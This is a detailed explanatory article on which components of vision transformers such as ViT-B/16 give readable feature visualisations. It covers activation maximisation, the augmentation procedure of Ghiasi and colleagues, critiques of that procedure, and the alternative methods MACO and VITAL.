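# Which parts of a vision transformer give readable feature visualisations

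## What is a feature visualisation, and which parts of a vision transformer could it show?

Feature visualisation is a method for showing what a single part of an image-recognition network responds to. A trained network turns a picture into many thousands of intermediate numbers, each of which is higher for some pictures than for others. The method takes one of these numbers, called a unit, and builds an artificial picture that makes it as high as possible. The visualisation is readable if a person recognises something in it, such as fur or a car wheel, and finds the same thing in the real photographs that activate the unit most. Researchers developed the method on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, has different parts. *What Do Vision Transformers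 Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) examines which of them give readable visualisations.

### Activation maximisation

Searching for such a picture is also called activation maximisation, a name introduced by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They kept the trained weights fixed and searched among all images x of a given overall magnitude ‖x‖ = ρ for the one that maximised h(x), the activation of the chosen unit. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly computed the gradient of h with respect to the pixels, moved the image a little way along it and rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the dataset, until h had almost stopped rising. Their networks were small, with three hidden layers and inputs of 28 × 28 pixels (handwritten digits) or 12 × 12 (patches of natural scenes). Most of the nine random starts they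 tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because nothing guarantees that h has a single peak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) later published optimised images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a much larger convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, in *Feature Visualization*.

Ideally, an image synthesised from scratch contains only what raises the unit's activation. One could instead search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most, but these are ambiguous. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch.

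In practice the image contains much else. Nguyen and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a convolutional classifier. The final image excites the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the search can change individually, and nothing in the gradient keeps a pixel similar to its neighbours. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that this gradient often has large high-frequency components, meaning abrupt changes from one pixel to the next, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of gradual ones. Many small changes that are meaningless to a person can thus add up to a strong activation. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that change a classifier's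 answer, exploit the same sensitivity.

Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to pooling and strided convolutions (filters that move several pixels at a time), which both create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the effect. Their explanation may partly apply to vision transformers, whose first step amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16 pixels.

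The usual remedy is to restrict the search. One way is to subtract a penalty R(x) for roughness and maximise h(x) − R(x). Another is to disturb the image at random before every step, so that a pattern which works only at one exact pixel alignment loses its advantage. Ghiasi and colleagues did both, disturbing the image with random shifts, colour changes and added noise.

Even a clear feature visualisation exaggerates the feature it shows. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised still images through a vision transformer coupled to a model of human brain activity. Their images for the FFA, a region of the cortex that responds to faces, produced a predicted response about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did. A feature visualisation is therefore a poor guide to a unit's typical inputs, and a person has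 to interpret it alongside real images.

### One image through ViT-B/16

Most work on this subject uses one model, ViT-B/16. The B stands for "Base", the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described, with 86 million parameters. The 16 means that each patch is 16 by 16 pixels.

ViT-B/16 cuts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 square patches, each of which holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The two figures match by coincidence, since ViT-L/16, the next size up, maps the same 768 pixel values to 1,024 numbers. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, plotted 128 of the filters that make up this map and found them strikingly similar to the filters of convolutional networks. The network then puts the CLS token,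 which belongs to no patch, at the front, making 197 tokens, and adds a learned position vector to each. At 384 × 384 pixels, a common resolution for fine-tuning, the grid has 576 patches, but each token still has 768 numbers.

The tokens now pass through 12 blocks of the same design. Each block has two layers, attention and feedforward, and each layer adds its output to the tokens it received:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

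z″ = z′ + Feedforward(LN(z′))

Here z is the tokens entering the block, z″ is the tokens leaving it, and LN is layer normalisation, which brings the numbers within each token to a standard scale. Each token's running vector of 768 numbers is called the residual stream. Every layer only adds to it, so a contribution from an early block can persist to the end.

Tokens exchange information only through attention. The attention layer has 12 parallel heads, each of which uses learned linear maps to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. Each query, key and value has 64 numbers, so the 12 heads together produce 768 of each kind per token. Within a head, the layer takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by √64 = 8, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted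 sum of all the tokens' values. A final linear map mixes the outputs of the 12 heads, 768 numbers in total, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

The feedforward layer processes each token separately. A linear map first expands the token from 768 numbers to 3,072. Each of these numbers then goes through the GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. A second linear map reduces the result to 768 numbers. The 3,072 numbers just after the GELU are the expansion neurons.

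After the twelfth block, the classifier uses only the CLS token. A final normalisation and one linear layer convert the token's 768 numbers into a score for each class. Information in the patch tokens can affect the prediction only if attention has copied it to the CLS token.

This leaves seven places in each block where one could pick a unit:

| Place in the block | Numbers per token | Over all 12 blocks |
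|---|---|---|
| Queries | 768 (12 heads × 64) | 9,216 |
| Keys | 768 (12 heads × 64) | 9,216 |
| Values | 768 (12 heads × 64) | 9,216 |
| Attention output | 768 | 9,216 |
| Expansion neurons | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Feedforward output | 768 | 9,216 |
| Residual stream after the block | 768 | 9,216 |

The model has more expansion neurons than the 27,648 queries, keys and values combined. The entry for the residual stream counts the same 768 coordinates at 12 depths, and the readings at neighbouring depths overlap heavily.

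There is less choice in a convolutional network, whose layers produce feature maps with a height, a width and a set of channels. The channels are the natural things to visualise. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a vision transformer has no single equivalent. Grad-CAM marks the regions of an image behind a prediction, and using it involves the same choice of where to read. They audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers and found that most did not fully specify how they had adapted the method. Wall and colleagues define six places to read inside a block. These include the output of the feedforward layer but not its wider middle stage, which matters most here.

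### What counts as a unit

Each place holds a separate vector for every token, so after choosing a place we must also choose which numbers to maximise. Ghiasi and colleagues define a unit as one coordinate read at all patches. They take the i-th number from each patch's vector in a given layer, which gives 196 numbers for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and maximise the sum. An image that repeats a pattern that raises this coordinate in every patch therefore scores higher than one that shows it once.

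The definition follows the practice for convolutional networks. Olah and colleagues distinguish a neuron, which is one channel at one position, from the whole channel across all positions, and they made most of their images for channels. Expansion neurons are closely analogous to channels because the feedforward layer applies the same weights to every token, just as a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position. Arranging an expansion neuron's 196 values on the 14 × 14 grid also gives a map of where in the photograph it is active.

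It is weaker in one respect. An early convolutional filter depends only on a small window of pixels, whose size is fixed by the network's design. In a vision transformer, every token can draw on the full image from the first attention layer onwards, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers do attend to most of it. A high number at one patch may therefore be caused by something elsewhere in the image. How often this happens has to be checked on the trained model.

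Papers also use words like "channel" and "neuron" for different parts of the network. Zhu and Cangelosi use "channel" for one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's hidden state in ViT-B/16, aggregated across all tokens, and not for one of the 3,072 expansion neurons. The neurons in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) belong to the output layer of the feedforward network. Pictures from these papers and from Ghiasi and colleagues show different kinds of units, so one cannot simply pool them as evidence about expansion neurons, even though they may look alike.

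### The claim of 2022

Ghiasi and colleagues reported that standard feature visualisation gives uninterpretable images full of high-frequency patterns when applied to the keys, queries and values of vision transformers. They reported that the same tools give readable images when applied to the expansion neurons of the feedforward layers.

They hypothesised that the network packs too many concepts into 768 numbers, while 3,072 numbers leave room to keep the concepts apart.

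A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit whose optimised images contain cats, foxes and car bodies. An image optimised for such a unit may show only one of the things it responds to, or a blend that resembles none of them.

Superposition is one possible cause. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word for a layer that represents more features than it has coordinates. A feature here is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents with its own direction in the space of activations. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere, because each active feature looks a little like several others, but the interference is small if features are rarely active together. In one demonstration,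 a small network was given five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were tiny networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far the results generalise to real networks.

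Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that they can also occur without it. A layer with no more features than coordinates can still have polysemantic units if the features' directions are rotated away from the coordinates, because each coordinate then picks up a bit of several features. An unreadable visualisation of a key or a value could have either cause, so it does not by itself show that the layer is too narrow.

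A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find feature directions that do not line up with the coordinates. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. *SALVE* (2025) describes an SAE for ViT-B/16 whose entries were mostly specific to a class. The dominant entry for churches, for instance, picked out the church building in photographs. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve and Khajuria (2026) trained SAEs on the CLS token at different layers and stages of training to follow how features form and move between layers. The activation of an SAE entry, like the value of a single coordinate, is a differentiable function of the image, so activation maximisation can target either.

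## How is the image made, and what do jitter, colour shift and noise contribute?

Ghiasi and colleagues added a penalty on total variation and three random disturbances of the image (jitter, ColorShift and pixel noise) to ordinary activation maximisation. All their pictures of expansion neurons come from this procedure, so their 2022 claim depends partly on what the additions do. They published no ablation, a test that removes one ingredient at a time. The nearest substitute is in *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), an earlier paper by Ghiasi, Kazemi and four colleagues on a different task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later considered the procedure for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) but decided not to use it.

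### The objective

Written out, the sum that the search maximises is

L(x) = Σ_p (A_p)_i

where A_p is the vector of patch p in the chosen layer and i is the chosen coordinate. The CLS token stays out of it.

Many weak responses can therefore add up to more than one strong response. Suppose a neuron responds to wheels. One large, perfect wheel might bring a single patch to 10 and leave the others near zero, for a total of about 10. An image tiled with small, mediocre wheels that bring all 196 patches to 2 scores 392, so the search will favour the tiled image. Each empty patch takes little off the total, because the GELU never returns less than about −0.17.

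Repetition in a visualisation is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects repetition. Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron for which repetition did seem to matter, in a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. The optimised image showed a crowd of people, which alone could not establish whether the neuron responded to repetition or to people. The photographs that activated it most also contained many copies of other things, so they concluded that the repetition mattered more than the kind of object.

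The other part of the objective is total variation, TV(x), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Ghiasi and colleagues penalise it with a weight of 0.00005. How much this matters depends on the exact definition of total variation. If it is the sum of absolute differences, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an image of pure random noise has a total variation of about 100,000 and a penalty of about 5. An image whose neighbouring pixels differ by 0.03 on average has a penalty of about 0.45. Raising the neuron's activation by only 0.1 in every patch adds 19.6 to the objective. By this rough estimate, the penalty is small and the random disturbances suppress most of the noise.

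### One run, step by step

The procedure for a single neuron goes as follows.

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Make eight copies of x. Shift each copy by a random amount, recolour it at random, and add fresh random noise to every pixel value, in that order.
3. Pass the eight copies through the network. Add up the chosen coordinate over all patches and all copies, and subtract the penalty for total variation.
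4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to x. The shift, the recolouring and the noise all let the gradient through, so the eight copies jointly determine one change to one image.
5. Change x by one step of Adam, a gradient method that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel value.
6. Draw new random disturbances and repeat, for 400 steps in total.

Ghiasi and colleagues call the use of several copies at once augmentation ensembling. They give the following settings:

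| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Jitter | up to 32 pixels in each direction, horizontally and vertically |
| ColorShift | per channel, offset between −1 and 1, scale between e⁻¹ and e¹ |
| Noise | standard deviation falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 |
| Copies per step | 8 |
| Steps | 400 |
| Optimiser | Adam with β = (0.5, 0.99) |
| Learning rate | starts at 0.1 and falls to 0 along a cosine curve |
| Weight of total variation | 0.00005 |

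One run uses 3,200 disturbed copies, and it took at most 90 seconds on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The learning rate at step t is 0.05 × (1 + cos(πt/400)), which gives 0.085 at step 100, 0.05 at step 200 and 0.015 at step 300. The standard deviation of the noise at those steps is 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. Because the learning rate and the noise fall together, the image changes most while the noise is strong.

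Anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper has to correct or interpret several details. The full objective, as printed, reads

x* = argmax_x Σ_k [ L(a_k(x)) + λ TV(a_k(x)) ]

where a_k(x) is the k-th disturbed copy. With a positive λ, the plus sign rewards roughness, whereas the text describes a penalty. The sign should be a minus. The noise formula gives a standard deviation of 1, but the appendix has it start at 0.5 and fall to 0. The appendix also lists "mean" and "std" values of 1.0 for ColorShift, and these only make sense as the limits of the two random ranges in the formula.

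A smaller oddity is that the equation measures total variation on the disturbed copies. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes neighbouring pixels differ by 0.56 on average. If two neighbouring pixels in the underlying image differ by 0.03, the penalty pushes them together only about 3% as strongly as it would on a clean image. If the equation is applied as written, the penalty has almost no effect on small differences until the noise has nearly gone.

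Ghiasi and colleagues released their code, and a developer, zer0int (2024), adapted it in *CLIP-ViT-Visualization* for CLIP models, which are trained on images and captions. Its description covers the choice of model, optimiser and layer, but does not make clear the sign of the penalty or the level of the noise.

### Jitter and the patch grid

Without jitter, the search could fit the image to the fixed patch grid of ViT-B/16. It could fill each patch with a pattern that activates the neuron and leave an abrupt seam at every border, because no patch contains both sides of a seam. The resulting image would show the position of the grid as much as what activates the neuron.

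Jitter shifts the image relative to the patch grid before every step. Whole-pixel shifts from −32 to 32 give 65 possibilities along each axis. With a 16-pixel grid, the alignment depends only on the remainder when the shift is divided by 16. Five of the 65 shifts (−32, −16, 0, 16 and 32) leave a remainder of 0, and four leave each of the other 15 remainders, so the alignments are almost equally likely (7.7% against 6.2%). For the 32-pixel patches of ViT-B/32, three shifts leave a remainder of 0 and two leave each of the other remainders (4.6% against 3.1%).

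Horizontal and vertical shifts together give 256 alignments with the 16-pixel grid. A tile that works at only one alignment would line up correctly in fewer than one copy in 150 and straddle the grid borders in the rest. Over 400 steps, the optimisation therefore builds up a pattern that works at most alignments. A smaller range, such as shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction, would reach only 9 of the 16 positions along each axis.

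Ghiasi and colleagues took their jitter from earlier work on inverting image classifiers and do not present it as a way to handle the patch grid. The range they chose still covers the grid well, so patch borders are unlikely to explain the patterns in their pictures, whichever component they visualised.

Jitter has less effect on fine patterns that repeat across the image. Stripes one pixel wide are the extreme case, since a two-pixel shift leaves them unchanged. The search can still produce them if a unit responds to them across the whole image.

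### ColorShift

ColorShift multiplies each colour channel by a random scale σ and adds a random offset μ:

CS(x) = σx + μ, with μ uniform between −1 and 1, and σ = e^u with u uniform between −1 and 1

The scale lies between 0.37 and 2.72. All pixels of a copy share the same three scales and three offsets.

Suppose a brown pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) sits next to a darker one with (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the random scales are 1.65, 0.45 and 1.00, and the offsets are −0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the first pixel becomes (0.69, 0.58, 0.90), a pale violet, and the second becomes (0.20, 0.49, 0.80), a strong blue. The edge between them remains, though the difference grows from 0.30 to 0.49 in red, shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09 in green and stays at 0.10 in blue. The offset cancels in the difference between the pixels, and the scale is never negative, so the brighter side of an edge stays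 brighter in each channel.

A pattern that excites the neuron only through one exact combination of colours will fail in most copies, so the process favours patterns that work through shapes and contrasts. The colour shift is severe, because a channel value of 1 can end up anywhere between −0.63 and 3.72, a range that extends far beyond that of a normal picture. It probably works poorly for a neuron that responds to one narrow hue, and it probably makes the colours in the finished image less reliable than the shapes.

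Most of the evidence for ColorShift comes from *Plug-In Inversion*, which introduced it together with ensembling. The paper studied class inversion, which means constructing an image that a classifier assigns to a chosen class, such as "tugboat". Earlier methods relied on penalties like total variation, whose weights had to be retuned for each network. Ghiasi, Kazemi and their co-authors wanted one set of augmentations that would work for any architecture without tuning.

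The ablations mainly used a robust ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to resist adversarial examples. Without ColorShift, the image was noisy when total variation had a low weight and blurred when it had a high one. With ColorShift, changing the weight made little difference. In the ensembling test, larger sets of copies gave slightly better images, but very small sets already gave satisfactory ones. The later paper's choice of eight copies is therefore unlikely to be critical.

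A robust network is favourable for such a test because, as Zimmermann and colleagues explain, it has fewer directions in which tiny changes to the image produce large changes in the output, so there is less adversarial noise to suppress. An ablation on this network shows that ColorShift makes the penalty easier to set, but it can't show how much ColorShift helps in an ordinary vision transformer, where adversarial noise is a worse problem.

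*Plug-In Inversion* includes a quantitative test on a vision transformer. The researchers generated one image per ImageNet class from ViT-B/32 with their own method and one with DeepDream, an older technique, then gave the images to a range of other trained classifiers. On average, the classifiers put 77.0% of the new method's images in the intended class, against 35.2% of DeepDream's. The new method's images also had a higher Inception score, 28.17 against 2.72. This score starts at 1 and rises when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. For ResMLP, a network that mixes information between patches without attention, the results were mixed.

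This result does not carry over directly to the pictures of expansion neurons, for two reasons. First, besides using jitter, ColorShift and ensembling, Plug-In Inversion starts from a small image and enlarges it in stages, which the later procedure does not do, so the improvement from 35.2% to 77.0% cannot be attributed to ColorShift alone. Second, Plug-In Inversion targets classes. A class score comes from the CLS token at the end of the network, and training pushed it to correspond to something a person can name. An expansion neuron in the middle of the network may not correspond to anything nameable, and its objective is a sum over patches. The result makes it credible that augmentations of this kind can produce recognisable images from a vision transformer, but it does not test whether they give a faithful picture of an inner neuron.

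### Noise, and the objection to it

The third disturbance is the one that the 2022 vision transformer paper added to this set. Ghiasi and colleagues call it Gaussian smoothing, which suggests a blur. It blurs nothing, and simply adds an independent random number to every pixel value. The name does fit the effect on the objective. Averaged over many noisy copies, the search climbs a smoothed version of the activation,

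H(x) = E[h(x + ε)], with ε normally distributed with standard deviation s

where h is the original activation and E is the average over the noise.

Suppose that h varies as a cosine along one direction in image space, with peaks a distance P apart. Averaging over the noise multiplies the cosine's amplitude by exp(−2π²s²/P²). At the starting level of s = 0.5, this leaves 0.7% of the amplitude when P = 1 and 82% when P = 5.

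A distance of 1, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, changes each value by 0.0026, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The noise therefore flattens narrow peaks that the search could reach through invisible changes, and mostly preserves broader ones. Adversarial patterns are, at least partly, narrow peaks. Eight copies per step give only a rough estimate of the average, but the errors partly cancel over 400 steps.

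The protection weakens as the noise decreases. By step 300, the same ripple with P = 1 is back to 73% of its height. The learning rate is low by then, but the schedule doesn't prevent the search from adding some adversarial detail at the end.

The noise is added after ColorShift, so its strength relative to the picture varies between copies. If ColorShift multiplies the contrast by 2.72, the starting noise is equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 on the original picture. If it multiplies the contrast by 0.37, the equivalent standard deviation is 1.36, which would obscure most photographs.

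Zimmermann and colleagues object to noise on this scale. They were comparing nine vision models by how well people could predict the behaviour of single units, and needed feature visualisations for each model. Their existing method worked on convolutional networks but gave no coherent images for the feedforward layers of vision transformers. The images from Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure did seem intelligible to them. Zimmermann and colleagues still left synthetic images of vision transformers out of the experiment, because the noise step "seems hard to justify".

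Their appendix describes this step as one that "just adds large-scale noise" and amounts to a random search for images that activate the unit. When they removed the step or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. They don't name the step, but it is almost certainly the Gaussian noise, since the only other additive term is ColorShift's offset, which is the same for all pixels in a channel.

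The term "random search" is hard to reconcile with the published equations. A random search tries arbitrary changes and keeps those that help. In the equations, noise is added to temporary copies of the image, and the image itself changes only along the gradient. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically achieves about 0.25% as much as a gradient step of the same length, so 3,200 random trials would make little progress. Averaging over noise is also an established technique, and Ghiasi and colleagues cite earlier uses of it to clean up gradients and to make classifiers robust.

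The second half of the objection is more serious, because if the images are readable only with strong noise, their readability depends on the noise level as well as on the neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues mention this in one sentence and show no examples, so it is an informal observation. But among the works discussed here, it is the only published report of what happens without the noise. Ghiasi and colleagues offer no ablation, and write only that the noise "facilitates better visualization" and that this combination of disturbances gave the best results.

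Ordinary convolutional networks also need random transformations to keep adversarial patterns out, but vision transformers seem to need stronger ones. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided vision transformers for this reason. They had built an automatic procedure to choose the number of steps and the strength of a diversity term for each unit, so that hand-tuned settings would not favour one model over another. Adding a special noise step for one architecture would have defeated that aim.

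Using the same settings throughout could bias the comparison between components of one network. Ghiasi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best pictures, and they report no separate search for keys, queries or values. If each kind of unit has its own best noise level, a single level could make one kind look readable and another unreadable. Running both kinds at several noise levels would settle this, and each image takes about 90 seconds.

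### Two alternatives: MACO and VITAL

Other researchers have tried to get readable images from vision transformers without heavy noise. MACO (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) restricts the search using the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to the finest stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Olah and colleagues had already searched over these waves instead of pixels, with a rescaling that holds back the fine ones. MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of a typical image and lets the search change only the phases.

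MACO limits high-frequency noise directly by keeping fine waves as weak as they are in natural photographs, however strongly the neuron might respond to them. The search can still change where the crests line up, which creates edges and shapes. It no longer needs a penalty weight or a noise level to suppress the fine waves.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that images from MACO and the standard Fourier method were still repetitive and hard to interpret, especially on newer architectures. They attributed this to the objective of maximising an activation. VITAL instead optimises the image so that its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images.

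For a class, the real images are a random selection from that class. For an inner neuron, they are the cropped patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. VITAL records how each channel's activations are distributed across these references, then compares them with the generated image's activations by sorting both. Suppose a channel has the values 0.2, 3.0 and 1.1 at three positions in the generated image, and typical values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the references. Matching them from smallest to largest gives a target of 0.1 for the 0.2, 0.5 for the 1.1 and 0.9 for the 3.0. The loss is the mean squared difference, here (0.01 + 0.36 + 4.41)/3 ≈ 1.59. Nearly all of it comes from the 3.0, so the next gradient step will mainly reduce that value.

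An image with a wheel in every patch maximises a sum over patches, but this loss penalises it unless the reference photographs also have wheels everywhere.

Matching the distributions alone would also reproduce things that often appear with the feature, such as the grass behind a bird. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target neuron. VITAL also keeps a small penalty on total variation.

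Görgün and colleagues tested class images from two large vision transformers, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32. In the table below, "own network" is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class, and "CLIP" is the share that a separate CLIP model assigns to it. FID measures the distance between the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Network | Images | Own network | CLIP | FID |
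|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% | 990.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 947.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% | 126.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | Real photographs | – | 64.8% | – |
| ViT-L/32 | Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% | 1,983.1 |
| ViT-L/32 | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% | 2,318.9 |
| ViT-L/32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% | 147.3 |
| ViT-L/32 | Real photographs | – | 65.8% | – |

The CLIP column is the most informative because CLIP had no part in making the images. VITAL has a very large lead there, and for ViT-L/16 its images do slightly better than real photographs, which fits the idea that VITAL produces a kind of prototype. The FID column deserves less weight because FID measures how well feature distributions match, and VITAL makes its images by matching them. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

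They also ran a three-part study with 58 people. In the first part, participants saw a class name and an image and rated the fit from 1 to 5. In the second, they rated how well a visualisation of an inner neuron matched the image crops that activate that neuron most. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as the competing methods in both parts. In the third, participants described a class image in their own words without a hint, and a language model measured how close each description was to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. At the 5% quantile, its similarity was close to 0.5, against 0.25 for the others.

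The third part is the most convincing, since participants had nothing to match the image against. The second is nearly circular, because VITAL builds its image of an inner neuron from the same kind of crops that participants compared it with.

The same dependence on real images limits what VITAL could show about which components are readable. Activation maximisation uses no photographs, so a recognisable wheel in the result must come from the network. VITAL, however, is given the top photographs at the start. If the top photographs for one coordinate of a key happened to share a subject, VITAL might well produce a recognisable picture of that subject even if it wasn't what drove the coordinate. A clear VITAL image is therefore good evidence about which features accompany a high activation, but weaker evidence that the single unit represents them.

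VITAL has not been fully tested inside a vision transformer either. Its main results for these networks are class images, and Görgün and colleagues leave relevance scores designed for transformers to future work.

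## What happened when keys, queries, values and feedforward neurons were visualised side by side?

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their procedure to several parts of ViT-B/16 and compared the results by eye. They found the images of expansion neurons "significantly more interpretable" than those of other layers. The word is informal here, because they ran no statistical test. Their published pictures cover five of the seven places in a block where one could pick a unit, and omit the attention output and the feedforward output:

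| Place | Units shown | Layers | Photographs alongside | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 6 | 1 and 11 | None | Fine patterns, nothing recognisable |
| Queries | 6 | 1 and 11 | None | Fine patterns, nothing recognisable |
| Values | 6 | 1 and 11 | None | Fine patterns, nothing recognisable |
| Residual stream entering attention | 48 | 0 to 11 | One per unit | Roughly meaningful early, worse with depth |
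| Expansion neurons | 49 in the appendix | 0 to 11 | One per unit | Readable |

The numbering starts at 0, so layer 1 is the second block and layer 11 is the last.

### The failures

Ghiasi and colleagues show coordinates 0, 1 and 2 of the keys, queries and values in layers 1 and 11, which makes 18 images. Adversarial, high-frequency patterns dominate the images, and the team reports that one can't tell the early layer from the deep one.

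The images of keys don't differ with depth, which suggests that something is wrong with them. The network computes a key in layer 11 from tokens that have passed through eleven blocks, so the key can depend on far more complex properties of a picture than a key in layer 1. Images of expansion neurons do change with depth. In ViT-B/32, they go from edges and textures in the early layers to parts and whole objects in the deep ones. The images of keys are therefore probably better evidence of how the search fails than of what the keys respond to.

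None of the 18 images comes with photographs that activate the same unit, so the published pictures don't show whether the top photographs for a given key have an obvious subject in common. If the photographs do, the search failed on a unit that responds to something nameable.

The 18 images also probably cover only two of the model's 144 heads. Implementations normally store the heads one after another, with 64 coordinates each, so coordinates 0, 1 and 2 would all belong to the first head in their layer.

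The appendix contains more failures, for the 768 numbers that enter each attention layer (the residual stream or a normalised copy of it). Ghiasi and colleagues show visualisations of coordinates 0 to 3 at all 12 layers, each next to the ImageNet validation photograph that activates the coordinate most. They judged the images roughly meaningful in the early layers and harder to interpret in the deeper ones, where they believe more features share the same 768 numbers.

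Some success in the earliest layer is unsurprising. Before the first attention layer, a coordinate depends only on its own patch, whose pixels have gone through a single linear map, so the function to maximise is much simpler.

The 48 pairs are closer to four coordinates followed through the network than to 48 separate tests. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that images of one coordinate at different depths can look similar because contributions to the residual stream persist from layer to layer.

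The paper's account of depth is not quite consistent. The main text describes the problem with keys, queries and values as "more extreme in deeper layers" and refers to the 18 images, but their caption describes early and deep layers as indistinguishable. Only the pictures of the residual stream support a trend with depth.

### How they checked an expansion neuron

Ghiasi and colleagues checked each optimised image against the ImageNet photographs that most activated the same neuron. They then plotted the neuron's activation at every patch of those photographs.

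The optimised image for one neuron in layer 5 looks like gravel. The validation photograph that activates this neuron most shows a lizard on a gravel road, so the photograph alone could mean that the neuron responds to either lizards or gravel. On the activation map, the neuron is strongly active at almost all the rocky patches and inactive at the patches that contain the lizard. The optimisation did not use this photograph, so the agreement between the two images is evidence that the neuron responds to gravel.

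The map shows where a feature is only if a neuron's activation at each patch depends mainly on that patch's content. Attention does not guarantee this, so Ghiasi and colleagues tested it. They took the photographs that activate each neuron most and counted a patch as active if its activation was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and measured how much of the original activity remained. If each patch's activation depends on its own content, blacking out 30% of the active patches should leave about 70% of the activity. They found this linear relation in every layer except the last. The maps are therefore a fair guide to location in the first eleven layers, at least for photographs that activate the neuron strongly.

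The map stops being useful in the last layer. One neuron there responds most to shopping carts, but its activation is fairly uniform across the photograph. Ghiasi and colleagues believe this happens because the last layer spreads much the same information over all tokens. A uniform map can't show whether the neuron responds to the cart or to something that usually surrounds carts, such as supermarket shelves. For such a neuron, one has to rely on the optimised image and on comparing several photographs.

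Even with a good map, a person has to judge whether the image, the photograph and the map agree. Ghiasi and colleagues made this judgement themselves, and they report no ratings by other people, numerical score or threshold for success.

### The choice of examples

They also don't explain how they chose which expansion neurons to publish, or say how many failed. For ViT-B/16, the picture labels in the appendix of Ghiasi and colleagues show, for instance, neurons 1, 2, 6, 9, 20 and 27 in layer 6. None of the 49 neurons is numbered above 37, although each layer has 3,072. Most likely they made images for the first few dozen neurons in each layer and published a selection.

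Starting with the first few dozen neurons is harmless, because their order in a trained network is arbitrary. Selecting among them is a problem if the selection favoured the clearest images. The failed visualisations seem to have been chosen differently, since they always show the first three or four coordinates with none skipped.

The labels also give a lower limit on how often the method worked. For layer 10 of ViT-B/32, the appendix shows 23 neurons numbered between 5 and 56, so at least 23 of the first 57 neurons, or 40%, gave an image that Ghiasi and colleagues thought worth publishing. The limit is much lower for layers 1 and 11 of ViT-B/16, from which the images of keys, queries and values come. The appendix shows two expansion neurons from layer 1 and three from layer 11, which is 5 out of 76, or about 7%, if Ghiasi and colleagues looked at the first 38 neurons in each layer. They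 may have left out readable images for lack of space, so the true rates may be much higher.

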